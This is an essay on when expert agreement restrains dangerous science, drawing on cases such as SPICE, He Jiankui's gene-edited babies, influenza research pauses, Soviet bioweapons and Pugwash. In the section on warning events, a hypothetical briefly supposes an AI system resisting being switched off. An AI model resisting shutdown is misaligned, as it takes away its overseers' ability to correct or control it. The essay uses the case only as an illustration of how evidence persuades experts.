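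Many at first denied that they had any choices to make. "We don't really make decisions around here," one laboratory director told Shannon Conley, a political scientist on the project. Later, during a conversation with her, one participant said, "I guess this really is a decision!"

Fisher reported to the US National Science Foundation, which funded the project, that about two-thirds of the studies had recorded practical changes to procedures or research directions. These changes were closely related to how often the visitors used the questions.

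| Use of the questions | Laboratories | Laboratories that changed something |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 11 | 11 |
| Infrequent | 11 | 9 |
| None | 8 | 0 |

The pattern is striking, but it doesn't prove that the questions caused the changes. The visitors chose whether to use the questions, and it must have been easier to do so in a laboratory already open to discussion. The visitors also recorded the results, and those who used the questions were more likely to notice when a decision changed, because the questions helped them describe how researchers made decisions. A better test would assign the questions to laboratories at random and have somebody else look for changes.

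Most of the changes were also small. *STIR*, the project's annual report (Fisher and Guston, 2011), describes a laboratory where several people started wearing lab coats again after a visitor asked about safety. In another laboratory, a researcher was studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates. He found nothing while testing the wet part of the cycle and switched to the dry part, an idea that had come up during the questions. The change improved his research, but it wasn't a response to a danger.

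In the example closest to a dispute over risk, a researcher stopped throwing nanomaterials out with the ordinary rubbish and called a meeting to decide whether they were hazardous waste. The group couldn't decide, and he complained that the discussion might have been a "waste of time". Even so, he had changed how he disposed of the materials, and he later worked with the visitor on an article arguing that such discussions are worthwhile.

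None of the researchers in these examples gave up a line of work because of where it might lead. The method seems good at getting scientists to treat consequences as part of their job, but it is unproven as a way of getting them to abandon research. It may work partly because it requires so little of them. In Fisher's earlier pilot study, nobody tried to change the researchers' decisions, yet one researcher changed several, according to a summary of Fisher and Mahajan's *Midstream Modulation of Nanotechnology Research in an Academic Laboratory*.

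A year and a half after one study, the laboratory's director said that changes had lasted only if they related to what the student wanted from the research. This is a reason to connect a precaution to something the scientist already cares about, such as reliable results, and to write the precaution down before the visitor leaves.

### Making approval depend on the answers

A funder can require researchers to answer questions before it lets them go ahead. The best-documented example is SPICE, a British project that began in 2010 to study whether particles sprayed into the stratosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Its engineers planned to fly a tethered balloon at a height of one kilometre and pump roughly a paddling pool's worth of water through a hose. The full-scale version would be more than 20 kilometres high.

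The water used in the test was harmless. Two university ethics committees approved the test, the first on the grounds that it involved no animals or human subjects. Stilgoe explains in *Experiment Earth* (2015) that most of the project's critics worried more about the test succeeding than about it going wrong. Ordinary safety review doesn't address that worry because it covers only the experiment, not what the experiment might lead to.

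The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the main funder, therefore added a staged review with five criteria. In June 2011 a panel agreed that the team had dealt with the first two, safety and compliance with regulations. It wanted more work on the other three:

- how the team would explain the purpose of the test;
- what the technology might be used for, with what effects, and how the team would keep reviewing this;
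- how the team would find out what the public and interested groups thought.

In early September the panel's chairman advised postponing the test. A week later, with the council's encouragement, the team announced the test at a science festival, and the council postponed it later that month. The following April the project's leader, the volcanologist Matt Watson, decided to cancel it.

Other events came between the review and the cancellation. While preparing answers to awkward questions for the panel, the team discovered that some of its members were named in a patent application for a similar balloon. The applicant, Peter Davidson, had filed it less than a week before serving as an adviser at the workshop that awarded SPICE its funding. An inquiry found no evidence that anyone had used their position for personal gain. Watson cited the patent application and the lack of agreed rules for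 such experiments when explaining the cancellation.

Environmental groups had also written an open letter against the test, and the journal Nature reported the postponement as a response to their concerns. Stilgoe points out that the council made its decision before the letter arrived. But by his chronology, the team had warned the council that same day to expect the letter, so the opposition may still have influenced the decision. Stilgoe worked with the team and helped develop the ideas behind the review, so he had some reason to emphasise the review's role.

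The test was also easy to give up, because it accounted for about a tenth of the budget and the engineers who were to run it doubted its scientific value. They had included it partly to attract public attention. The rest of the research went on as planned. The review was probably the main cause of the postponement and a partial cause of the cancellation, since it brought the patent to the team's notice. There is little evidence that the review changed anyone's mind about geoengineering, which already made most of the researchers uneasy.

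SPICE also shows that bringing disciplines together isn't enough. The project came from a five-day workshop where researchers from different fields competed for a fixed sum of money. One engineer admitted that the engineers had arrived knowing nothing about climate science or its politics. The workshop that settled on mirror bacteria in 2019 had a similar weakness. A meeting meant to find flaws should invite different people and should not reward the boldest proposal.

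### Open letters

The environmental groups sent their letter to ministers, research councils and university heads, who could overrule the scientists, and made little attempt to win over the scientists themselves. A letter from within a field can instead show people with private doubts that others share them. The AI letters of 2015 and 2023 seem to have worked mostly in this way.

An open letter is a poor way to change an informed sceptic's mind, because it is usually too short to contain a new argument. It may also harden opinions by making people take sides in public. Berg's 1974 letter did change what scientists did, but it named the experiments to postpone, and its signatories were among those who would have done them. It also followed three years of private discussion, and it is probably right to hold such discussions before publishing a letter.

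### Does something have to go wrong first?

Some people doubt that any of these methods works without a warning event. A comparison of self-governance cases by Jia Yuan Loke, for the Center on Long-Term Risk, offers some support. In the successful cases, events such as the approach of war in 1939 had made the danger seem plausible. Efforts in nanotechnology, where events had done less to make the danger seem plausible, failed. Loke suggested pessimism about relying only on abstract arguments and distant dangers, and recommended connecting them to problems people already worry about and preparing to make use of a warning event.

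A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Loke also published the comparison, replied that the cases show only that a danger must seem plausible, not that events are the best way to make it seem so. Another reader warned that connecting distant dangers to familiar ones can backfire when the two aren't really alike. People may work on the wrong problem, or stop listening if they notice that the connection is weak.

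The first reply seems right. Nobody had fallen ill from recombinant DNA before the 1974 pause. There was also no accident behind the campaign against mirror life, which came after Loke's comparison. Chemists and biologists had made steady progress, but someone had to explain what their combined results meant.

An event may also persuade only people who already know the argument. Suppose two experts each put a danger at 2%, and an AI system then resists being switched off. One has followed the argument that such resistance would be ten times as likely if the danger were real, so her estimate rises to about 17%. The other thinks it is equally likely either way and stays at 2%. The figures are invented, but something similar may explain why ChatGPT alarmed Geoffrey Hinton but not Yann LeCun.

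It therefore makes sense to spread the argument before anything happens, even if few people act on it at first.

### A narrow limit or a broad halt

People who warn about a technology also have to decide what to ask for. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants major scientific bodies to rule out research that aims directly at creating mirror life. He told Ireland that this seemed "a simple ask", but that it is much harder to set limits on work that could lead to mirror life without aiming at it. He would prefer that nobody made mirror-image ribosomes, but he could accept their use in manufacturing if nobody ever put one into a cell.

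A narrow limit is easier to accept but may prevent less harm. Suppose a field has an 80% chance of accepting a narrow limit that removes 40% of the risk, and a 20% chance of accepting a broad halt that removes 90%. On average, proposing the narrow limit removes 32% of the risk and proposing the halt removes 18%. But if useful work just outside the narrow limit makes the dangerous step easy, the limit may remove only 20% of the risk. Its average then drops to 16%, slightly worse than the halt. The choice depends on how close the permitted research would bring the field to the dangerous step, which biologists dispute in the case of mirror ribosomes.

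Asking for a narrow limit before a broad halt usually makes sense, as long as the proposal specifies which discovery would reopen the discussion. Otherwise researchers may treat everything outside the limit as permanently approved. A broad halt is easier to justify when the dangerous step would be quick or hard to detect, because a narrow limit would then come too late.

Some sceptics will refuse both but may agree to an experiment, because those who expect a reassuring result have good reason to support one. Fady's centre has drawn up questions about mirror bacteria that researchers could safely investigate, including whether the immune system would detect the bacteria. Early computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against them.

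### What to publish

A warning about a dangerous technology can make some people interested in building it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "information hazard", distinguishes several ways in which true information can do harm, three of which matter most here. Detailed data, such as a design, can help someone build a weapon. A general idea can be enough to make them start looking for a way to build one. Drawing attention to a fact that is already public can show them which of many possibilities is worth pursuing.

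The graphite purity a reactor needs is an example of dangerous data. The idea of mirror life, however, had been in print since 1992, so the scientists who published their warning in 2024 couldn't have kept it secret. Their warning could still draw attention to it, since a report with dozens of eminent authors is a much stronger signal than an old letter.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Sceptics have no reason to trust a calculation they can't see, and silence can reveal that something is being hidden, as it did to Soviet physicists during the war. A reasonable compromise is to publish the reasons for expecting harm and leave out the methods. For example, someone can explain why immune cells would miss a mirror bacterium without explaining how to build one. A few trusted specialists, including at least one sceptic, can check the details privately.

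Before publishing a paper, it also helps to ask who would learn something new from it. If the likely builders already know its contents and the likely regulators don't, publication is probably worthwhile. If only the builders could use the information, a confidential briefing is safer.

### An imagined case

Imagine that Dr Lind runs a laboratory engineering a bacterium to digest waste plastic. A colleague worries that it could escape and attack pipes, cables and medical equipment, but Lind thinks this is absurd.

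The colleague asks a microbiologist Lind respects to talk to her alone. He first asks about her plans for the next two years and, with her permission, writes them down. Then he asks why she isn't worried. She says her bacterium works only in tanks heated to 60°C and would be harmless in cool soil. Her crux is therefore whether the bacterium can digest plastic at ordinary temperatures, rather than whether the technology is possible or whether safety is her job.

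Lind's colleague gives her the warning on one page, in four steps: the bacterium escapes, survives, digests plastic in the cold, and spreads faster than it dies. He asks her to find the step that fails, and she chooses the third. They invite a soil ecologist and an engineer. The ecologist points out that related bacteria sometimes adapt to the cold, which Lind hadn't known. The engineer explains which plastics would matter most, and Lind's colleague learns that the most important cables use one her bacterium can't digest, so the warning becomes narrower.

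They then agree on a test in a sealed laboratory. Before it starts, they write down that her colleague will withdraw the warning about the present strain if the bacterium digests less than 0.1% of a plastic sample in 90 days at 20°C. If it digests more, Lind will accept a limit. The only thing either has to concede in advance is that the result matters.

Suppose the bacterium digests 2%. Lind can keep her laboratory open, but she agrees not to make or keep any strain that digests plastic below 40°C. This hardly affects her work because her industrial process needs heat anyway. The limit lasts two years, but they will discuss it again sooner if another laboratory finds a strain that works in the cold. She publishes the test result, but not the genetic changes that would make the bacterium work better at low temperatures.

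The agreement says what an inspector should look for, because a promise to "work responsibly" would be impossible to check. Lind's funder makes the limit a condition of the next grant payment. Lind keeps a list of every strain in her freezers, and twice a year an inspector from outside the university picks some at random and tests them at 20°C. If five of 50 strains broke the limit, testing ten of the 50 would catch at least one about 69% of the time, and testing 20 would catch at least one about 93% of the time. The inspector also compares the list with the laboratory's orders for synthetic DNA, because a random sample can't include a strain that isn't on the list.

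After a year, the microbiologist compares Lind's work with the plans she described at their first meeting, which he wrote down. She had intended to develop a strain for unheated landfill sites but has dropped it. If his notes had shown that she never meant to work below 40°C, the inspections would still be useful, but the conversation would have made very little difference.

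## Does agreement among experts restrain those who never agreed?

Agreement among experts does little to restrain someone who rejects it, unless a funder or a government penalises those who defy it. The imagined deal with Dr Lind binds only her own laboratory, so it would not protect cables if another laboratory engineered a bacterium that digests plastic in the cold.

### Why one holdout is enough

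Suppose 20 groups could each build something dangerous, and each independently has a 95% chance of leaving it alone. The chance that all 20 leave it alone is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With only three groups it would be about 86%. For 20 groups to have a 90% chance of all leaving it alone, each would need about a 99.5% chance of doing so. If the 95% covers a single year, even three groups have only about a 21% chance of all leaving it alone for ten years.

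Even a well-meaning holdout can go ahead with a harmful project by overestimating its value. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine groups that all want to do good but judge a project's value with some random error. Suppose the project's true value is −1, the errors have a standard deviation of 1, and a group goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. Any one group has about a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that at least one does is about 50% with four groups and 97% with 20. Because the outcome depends on the most optimistic group, persuading the average expert may make no difference.

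One dissenter can also defeat a restraint that depends on everyone, as Joliot-Curie did when he refused to delay publication in 1939. But some dangers grow with the number of people who cause them. A country that had kept making CFCs after the Montreal Protocol would have harmed the ozone layer only in proportion to its output. The arithmetic above applies when a single act is enough to cause the harm, such as publishing a recipe or releasing an organism. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. One grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two, and they became the country's most hated pest.

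### Making the groups less independent

Norms, funding rules and laws help because they affect many groups at once. If 15 of the 20 groups depend on a funder that refuses to pay for the work, and none of them can find other money, only five groups could still do it, and the chance that all 20 abstain rises from 36% to 77%. A law that made each of the 20 groups 99% likely to abstain would raise that chance from 36% to 82%.

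A shared norm can have the same effect without changing the average group's reliability. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the norm holds and each group is 99.9% reliable, and a 10% chance that it collapses and each is only 51% reliable. The average is still about 95%, but all 20 groups now abstain about 88% of the time. When the norm collapses, though, about half of them go ahead.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways for well-meaning groups to correct for the problem. They can share their evidence, though that may not end the disagreement. A group can also demand a larger expected benefit before it acts, because it should suspect it is the most optimistic. Or the groups can vote and all accept the result, even those that still think it is wrong.

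Deciding who votes is difficult. Groups that thought a project harmful may never have acquired the means to carry it out, so a vote limited to groups that have the means favours going ahead. A group that intends to proceed whatever the result might also want a vote. Where no international law applies, obeying national laws leaves the same problem between countries, because the most permissive country decides whether the project can go ahead.

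There are also many historical examples of lone dissenters who did good. Most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues presumably opposed leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might have kept him quiet, but reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its objection on that concession. The objection seems strongest for acts like Ellsberg's, which let more people judge a question for themselves, and is much weaker for the release of an organism that nobody can take back.

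### He Jiankui and the gene-edited babies

In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to create babies from gene-edited embryos until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed that doing so was appropriate. They supported laboratory research on embryos. Their statement had no legal force.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but fertility clinics already had a reliable way to avoid passing it on, so the children gained little in exchange for an unknown risk.

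Very little prevented him from going ahead. The editing tool, CRISPR, was cheap and widely available, and he needed only a fertility clinic and some willing couples. Several American scientists knew of his plans, and some advised him against them, but none made them public. A Chinese court later found that he and his colleagues had forged ethics documents. He expected fame and seems to have thought people would accept his work once they saw healthy children.

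Scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously, and in 2019 a group that included two inventors of CRISPR methods called for a global moratorium. The Chinese state had more power to punish. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, and in 2021 China made implanting gene-edited embryos a specific crime. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, announced in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too. Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead.

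Some people are now preparing for the rules to change. At least two American companies are working towards editing embryos to prevent inherited disease, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). One of them, Origin Genomics in New York, tests its editing tools on stem cells taken from donated embryos. Its chief executive, Cathy Tie, wants to convince the world that the benefits outweigh the risks. American law forbids making babies from edited embryos, but each technical advance will make it easier for somebody in a more permissive country to do so.

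The 2015 statement may still have deterred others. Many laboratories could have done what He Jiankui did, but few are known to have tried. Some laboratories would have held back even without the statement because the method was unsafe.

### Fourteen years of pauses in influenza research

Influenza researchers themselves agreed to a pause, but most never accepted that the work should end. In 2011 two virologists, Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had made forms of H5N1 bird flu that spread between mammals. They wanted to know how easily the virus might do so in nature. Estimates of H5N1's fatality rate in people ranged from 1% to 60% (Rozell, *Dangerous Science*, 2020). Critics feared that an engineered virus would escape or that terrorists would copy it.

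In January 2012 leading influenza laboratories voluntarily stopped this kind of H5N1 research. They had planned to stop for 60 days but waited about a year while governments wrote new rules. Because the laboratories expected to resume, they had a reason to comply whatever they thought of the danger.

The American rules of 2013 covered experiments on H5N1 and, later, H7N9. They didn't cover H7N1, which another team made transmissible between mammals in 2014. Kawaoka's laboratory built a virus similar to the 1918 pandemic virus. His university's safety committee had not classed the project as research that others could misuse, although Rozell reports that biosecurity experts agreed it was.

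The next pause followed a series of accidents. In 2014 workers at a government laboratory in Atlanta were exposed to live anthrax, another laboratory there contaminated a mild flu sample with a dangerous strain, and forgotten vials of smallpox virus turned up at a government site in Maryland. That October the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make influenza more dangerous. Unlike the 2012 pause, this one did not depend on virologists' consent.

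The government then paid $1.1 million for an independent study of the risks and benefits, which ran to more than 1,000 pages. For a strain as deadly as the 1918 virus, the consultants estimated that a laboratory accident would start a pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years and kill up to 80 million people. If each pandemic killed 80 million, the average would be about 6,000 to 143,000 deaths a year. That range was too wide to settle the dispute. The NIH lifted the funding pause in December 2017, and in 2018 the government allowed Fouchier and Kawaoka to continue. Rozell concludes that the field was essentially back where it had started.

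A stricter American policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. ("Gain-of-function" research gives a germ new abilities or strengthens existing ones.) In July 2025 the NIH said it was suspending funding for 40 experiments, but the White House missed its own September deadline for a new policy, as Reason (2025) reported.

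The replacement finally came out in July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for experiments that make a germ more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist vaccines, and could seriously harm society. Scientists must declare in writing whether a project falls under the ban, and a review board may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations. A scientist who fails to report such work can lose federal funding for up to five years.

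The policy bans only the use of American public money. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and longtime critic of such research, reads it as a ban on experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's (Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*), but Fouchier works in the Netherlands and could look for European funding. A footnote acknowledges that stopping all such research by American organisations would require further legislation, and a working group is to consider what to do about private funding.

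Another footnote puts creating mirror organisms in the prohibited category. An American scientist who never signed the 2024 warning therefore can't use federal grants to build one, though a private donor could still pay for it.

The policy doesn't rest on agreement among experts. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy's broad categories will hinder the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society would rather fund safer facilities and better training. A serious drawback of binding rules is that they also stop people who may have good reasons to continue. The policy's effect will depend largely on how agencies interpret the categories. Cobb (2026) writes in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that agencies have 120 days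 to publish guidance, but the policy itself allows 180. Experiments that the NIH suspended in 2025 remain suspended until the guidance is final.

### One government persuaded, another not

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist, helped persuade the United States to give up biological weapons. In 1963, while advising the government on arms control, he was told by an officer at the army's biological weapons centre that germs would be a much cheaper weapon than nuclear bombs. Meselson concluded that this was a reason for America not to develop them, because a country with a huge lead in expensive weapons had nothing to gain from showing others how to kill millions of people cheaply.

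The argument appealed to officials because it was based on American interests and did not require them to change their moral views. Meselson also knew Henry Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague who became President Nixon's national security adviser in 1969, and sent him papers on the subject. That November, Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile.

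Meselson was only one of the reasons Nixon renounced biological weapons. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had already asked for a review, other scientific advisers reached similar conclusions, and many officers doubted that the weapons would be useful in battle. Nixon also wanted to look like a peacemaker during an unpopular war. Meselson probably made a complete renunciation more likely, though some cuts might well have come without him.

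In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a convention that banned developing and possessing biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union then expanded its programme, hiding much of the work in a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

Soviet scientists had helped to bring this about. According to Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov convinced Soviet leaders that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. The military money would also help Soviet biology catch up with the West. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues didn't believe Nixon's announcement and assumed the Americans were continuing in secret. Meselson's argument about cheap weapons ought to have appealed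 to Moscow too, since it also had many nuclear bombs. But a government that thinks its rival is cheating will see little benefit in stopping.

The programme was well hidden. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Meselson himself considered this plausible during the 1980s. He changed his mind after leading a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992 that mapped the victims and found that most had been downwind of the plant on the same day. President Yeltsin admitted that year that the programme had continued in breach of the treaty.

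### What the Pugwash scientists changed

Soviet leaders sometimes listened to scientists from abroad, or at least to their own scientists who had met them. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries, Szilard among them, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash in July 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. Joseph Rotblat, who organised many of the later meetings, had left the Manhattan Project in 1944 when he learned that Germany was not going to build a bomb. His departure had not slowed the project, and through Pugwash he tried to influence the governments that now had nuclear weapons.

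The political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes the strongest case for Pugwash and similar contacts in his 1999 book *Unarmed Forces*. He used Soviet archives, memoirs and interviews to trace how ideas travelled from foreign scientists to Soviet ones and then to the leadership. In his account, the centralised Soviet system made it hard for a scientist to get a hearing, but an idea could quickly become policy once the leader accepted it.

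Governments couldn't agree on how to detect secret underground nuclear tests. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic stations that would record tremors. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept three on Soviet territory. The two sides still disagreed about inspections, and their 1963 treaty banned all tests except those underground. France and China refused to sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

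Missile defence is a better example of Soviet experts changing their minds. At a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, two American scientists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, argued that such defences would drive an arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. Soviet participants were hostile at first, since defending one's own people seemed obviously good. Over the next few years, several came to accept the argument. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that severely limited missile defences.

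In the 1980s Soviet scientists who had kept in touch with American colleagues told Mikhail Gorbachev that the Soviet Union could defeat President Reagan's planned missile shield with decoys and extra warheads, and didn't need to build its own. Gorbachev largely followed this advice. He had also stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1985 and let American scientists set up seismic equipment near the main Soviet test site. But the United States refused to stop its own tests, so the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987.

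Evangelista shows that the ideas reached Soviet leaders, but it is harder to show that they changed what the leaders did. The Soviet Union had other reasons to sign a treaty in 1972, because its missile defence around Moscow was expensive and worked badly, and it wanted to limit the one the United States was starting to build. Gorbachev needed to cut military spending and chose which scientists to listen to. Soviet delegates needed official permission to attend Pugwash meetings, and participants are likely to exaggerate their own importance in their memoirs. The contacts probably helped leaders recognise an option that already suited them, and may have led them to decide sooner.

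Pugwash scientists discussed biological weapons as early as 1959, and Meselson took part in later meetings, but the Soviet programme grew regardless. The scientists who ran it didn't discuss it with foreigners, and outsiders couldn't check on it.

### The conditions for restraint

If *N* groups can carry out a dangerous act and each has a probability *q* of abstaining, the chance that all abstain is *q* to the power *N*. Restraint can therefore fail because too many groups have the means or because each has too much reason to act.

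The number of groups able to develop a technology depends largely on the cost of entry and tends to rise as the technology matures. If the number grows from three to 20, each group's chance of going ahead must fall from 5% to about 0.8% to keep the chance that they all hold back at 86%. An agreement that works among a few pioneers may therefore fail ten years later even if none of them has changed their mind.

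Whether a group will hold back depends on what it would gain from breaking the rules, how likely it is to be caught, and what would happen if it were. In an invented example, a group would gain 10 units from a forbidden project and lose 100 if caught. With a 5% chance of discovery, its expected loss is 5, which is less than the gain, so it has a reason to go ahead. With a 20% chance, its expected loss is 20, so it has a reason to stop. Deterrence therefore needs both a real chance of discovery and a penalty that someone will enforce.

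| Case | Who could defect | Could outsiders tell? | Gain from defecting | Binding rule | Did restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A small field | Usually, through publication | A few months' lead | Funding rules soon afterwards | Apparently yes |
| CFCs after 1987 | A few producers | Yes, through production and trade | Small, given substitutes | Treaty with trade restrictions | Largely |
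| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | Many laboratories and clinics | Not until the announcement | Fame | Weak | No |
| Influenza experiments | A limited number of specialist laboratories | Usually, through publication | Discoveries and careers | Funding rules that changed repeatedly | Only during the pauses |
| Soviet biological weapons | One powerful state | Hardly at all | A suspected military advantage | Treaty without inspections | No |

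The Soviet case shows that having few capable actors isn't enough, because a single state with a motive and a good way to hide its work defeated the agreement. AI companies are also few, but each stands to gain a lot by continuing while its competitors stop. On these criteria, the prospects for restraining work on mirror life look promising for now, since it would be expensive to build and offers little profit. But a secret state programme would be hard to detect, and the cost will fall.

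Agreement among experts can help most by getting a rule written while few people have the means to break it. Interim rules followed within a day of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. After the 2015 summit on gene editing, three years passed before the first gene-edited twins were born in China, and the country took more than two further years to make implanting gene-edited embryos a specific crime.
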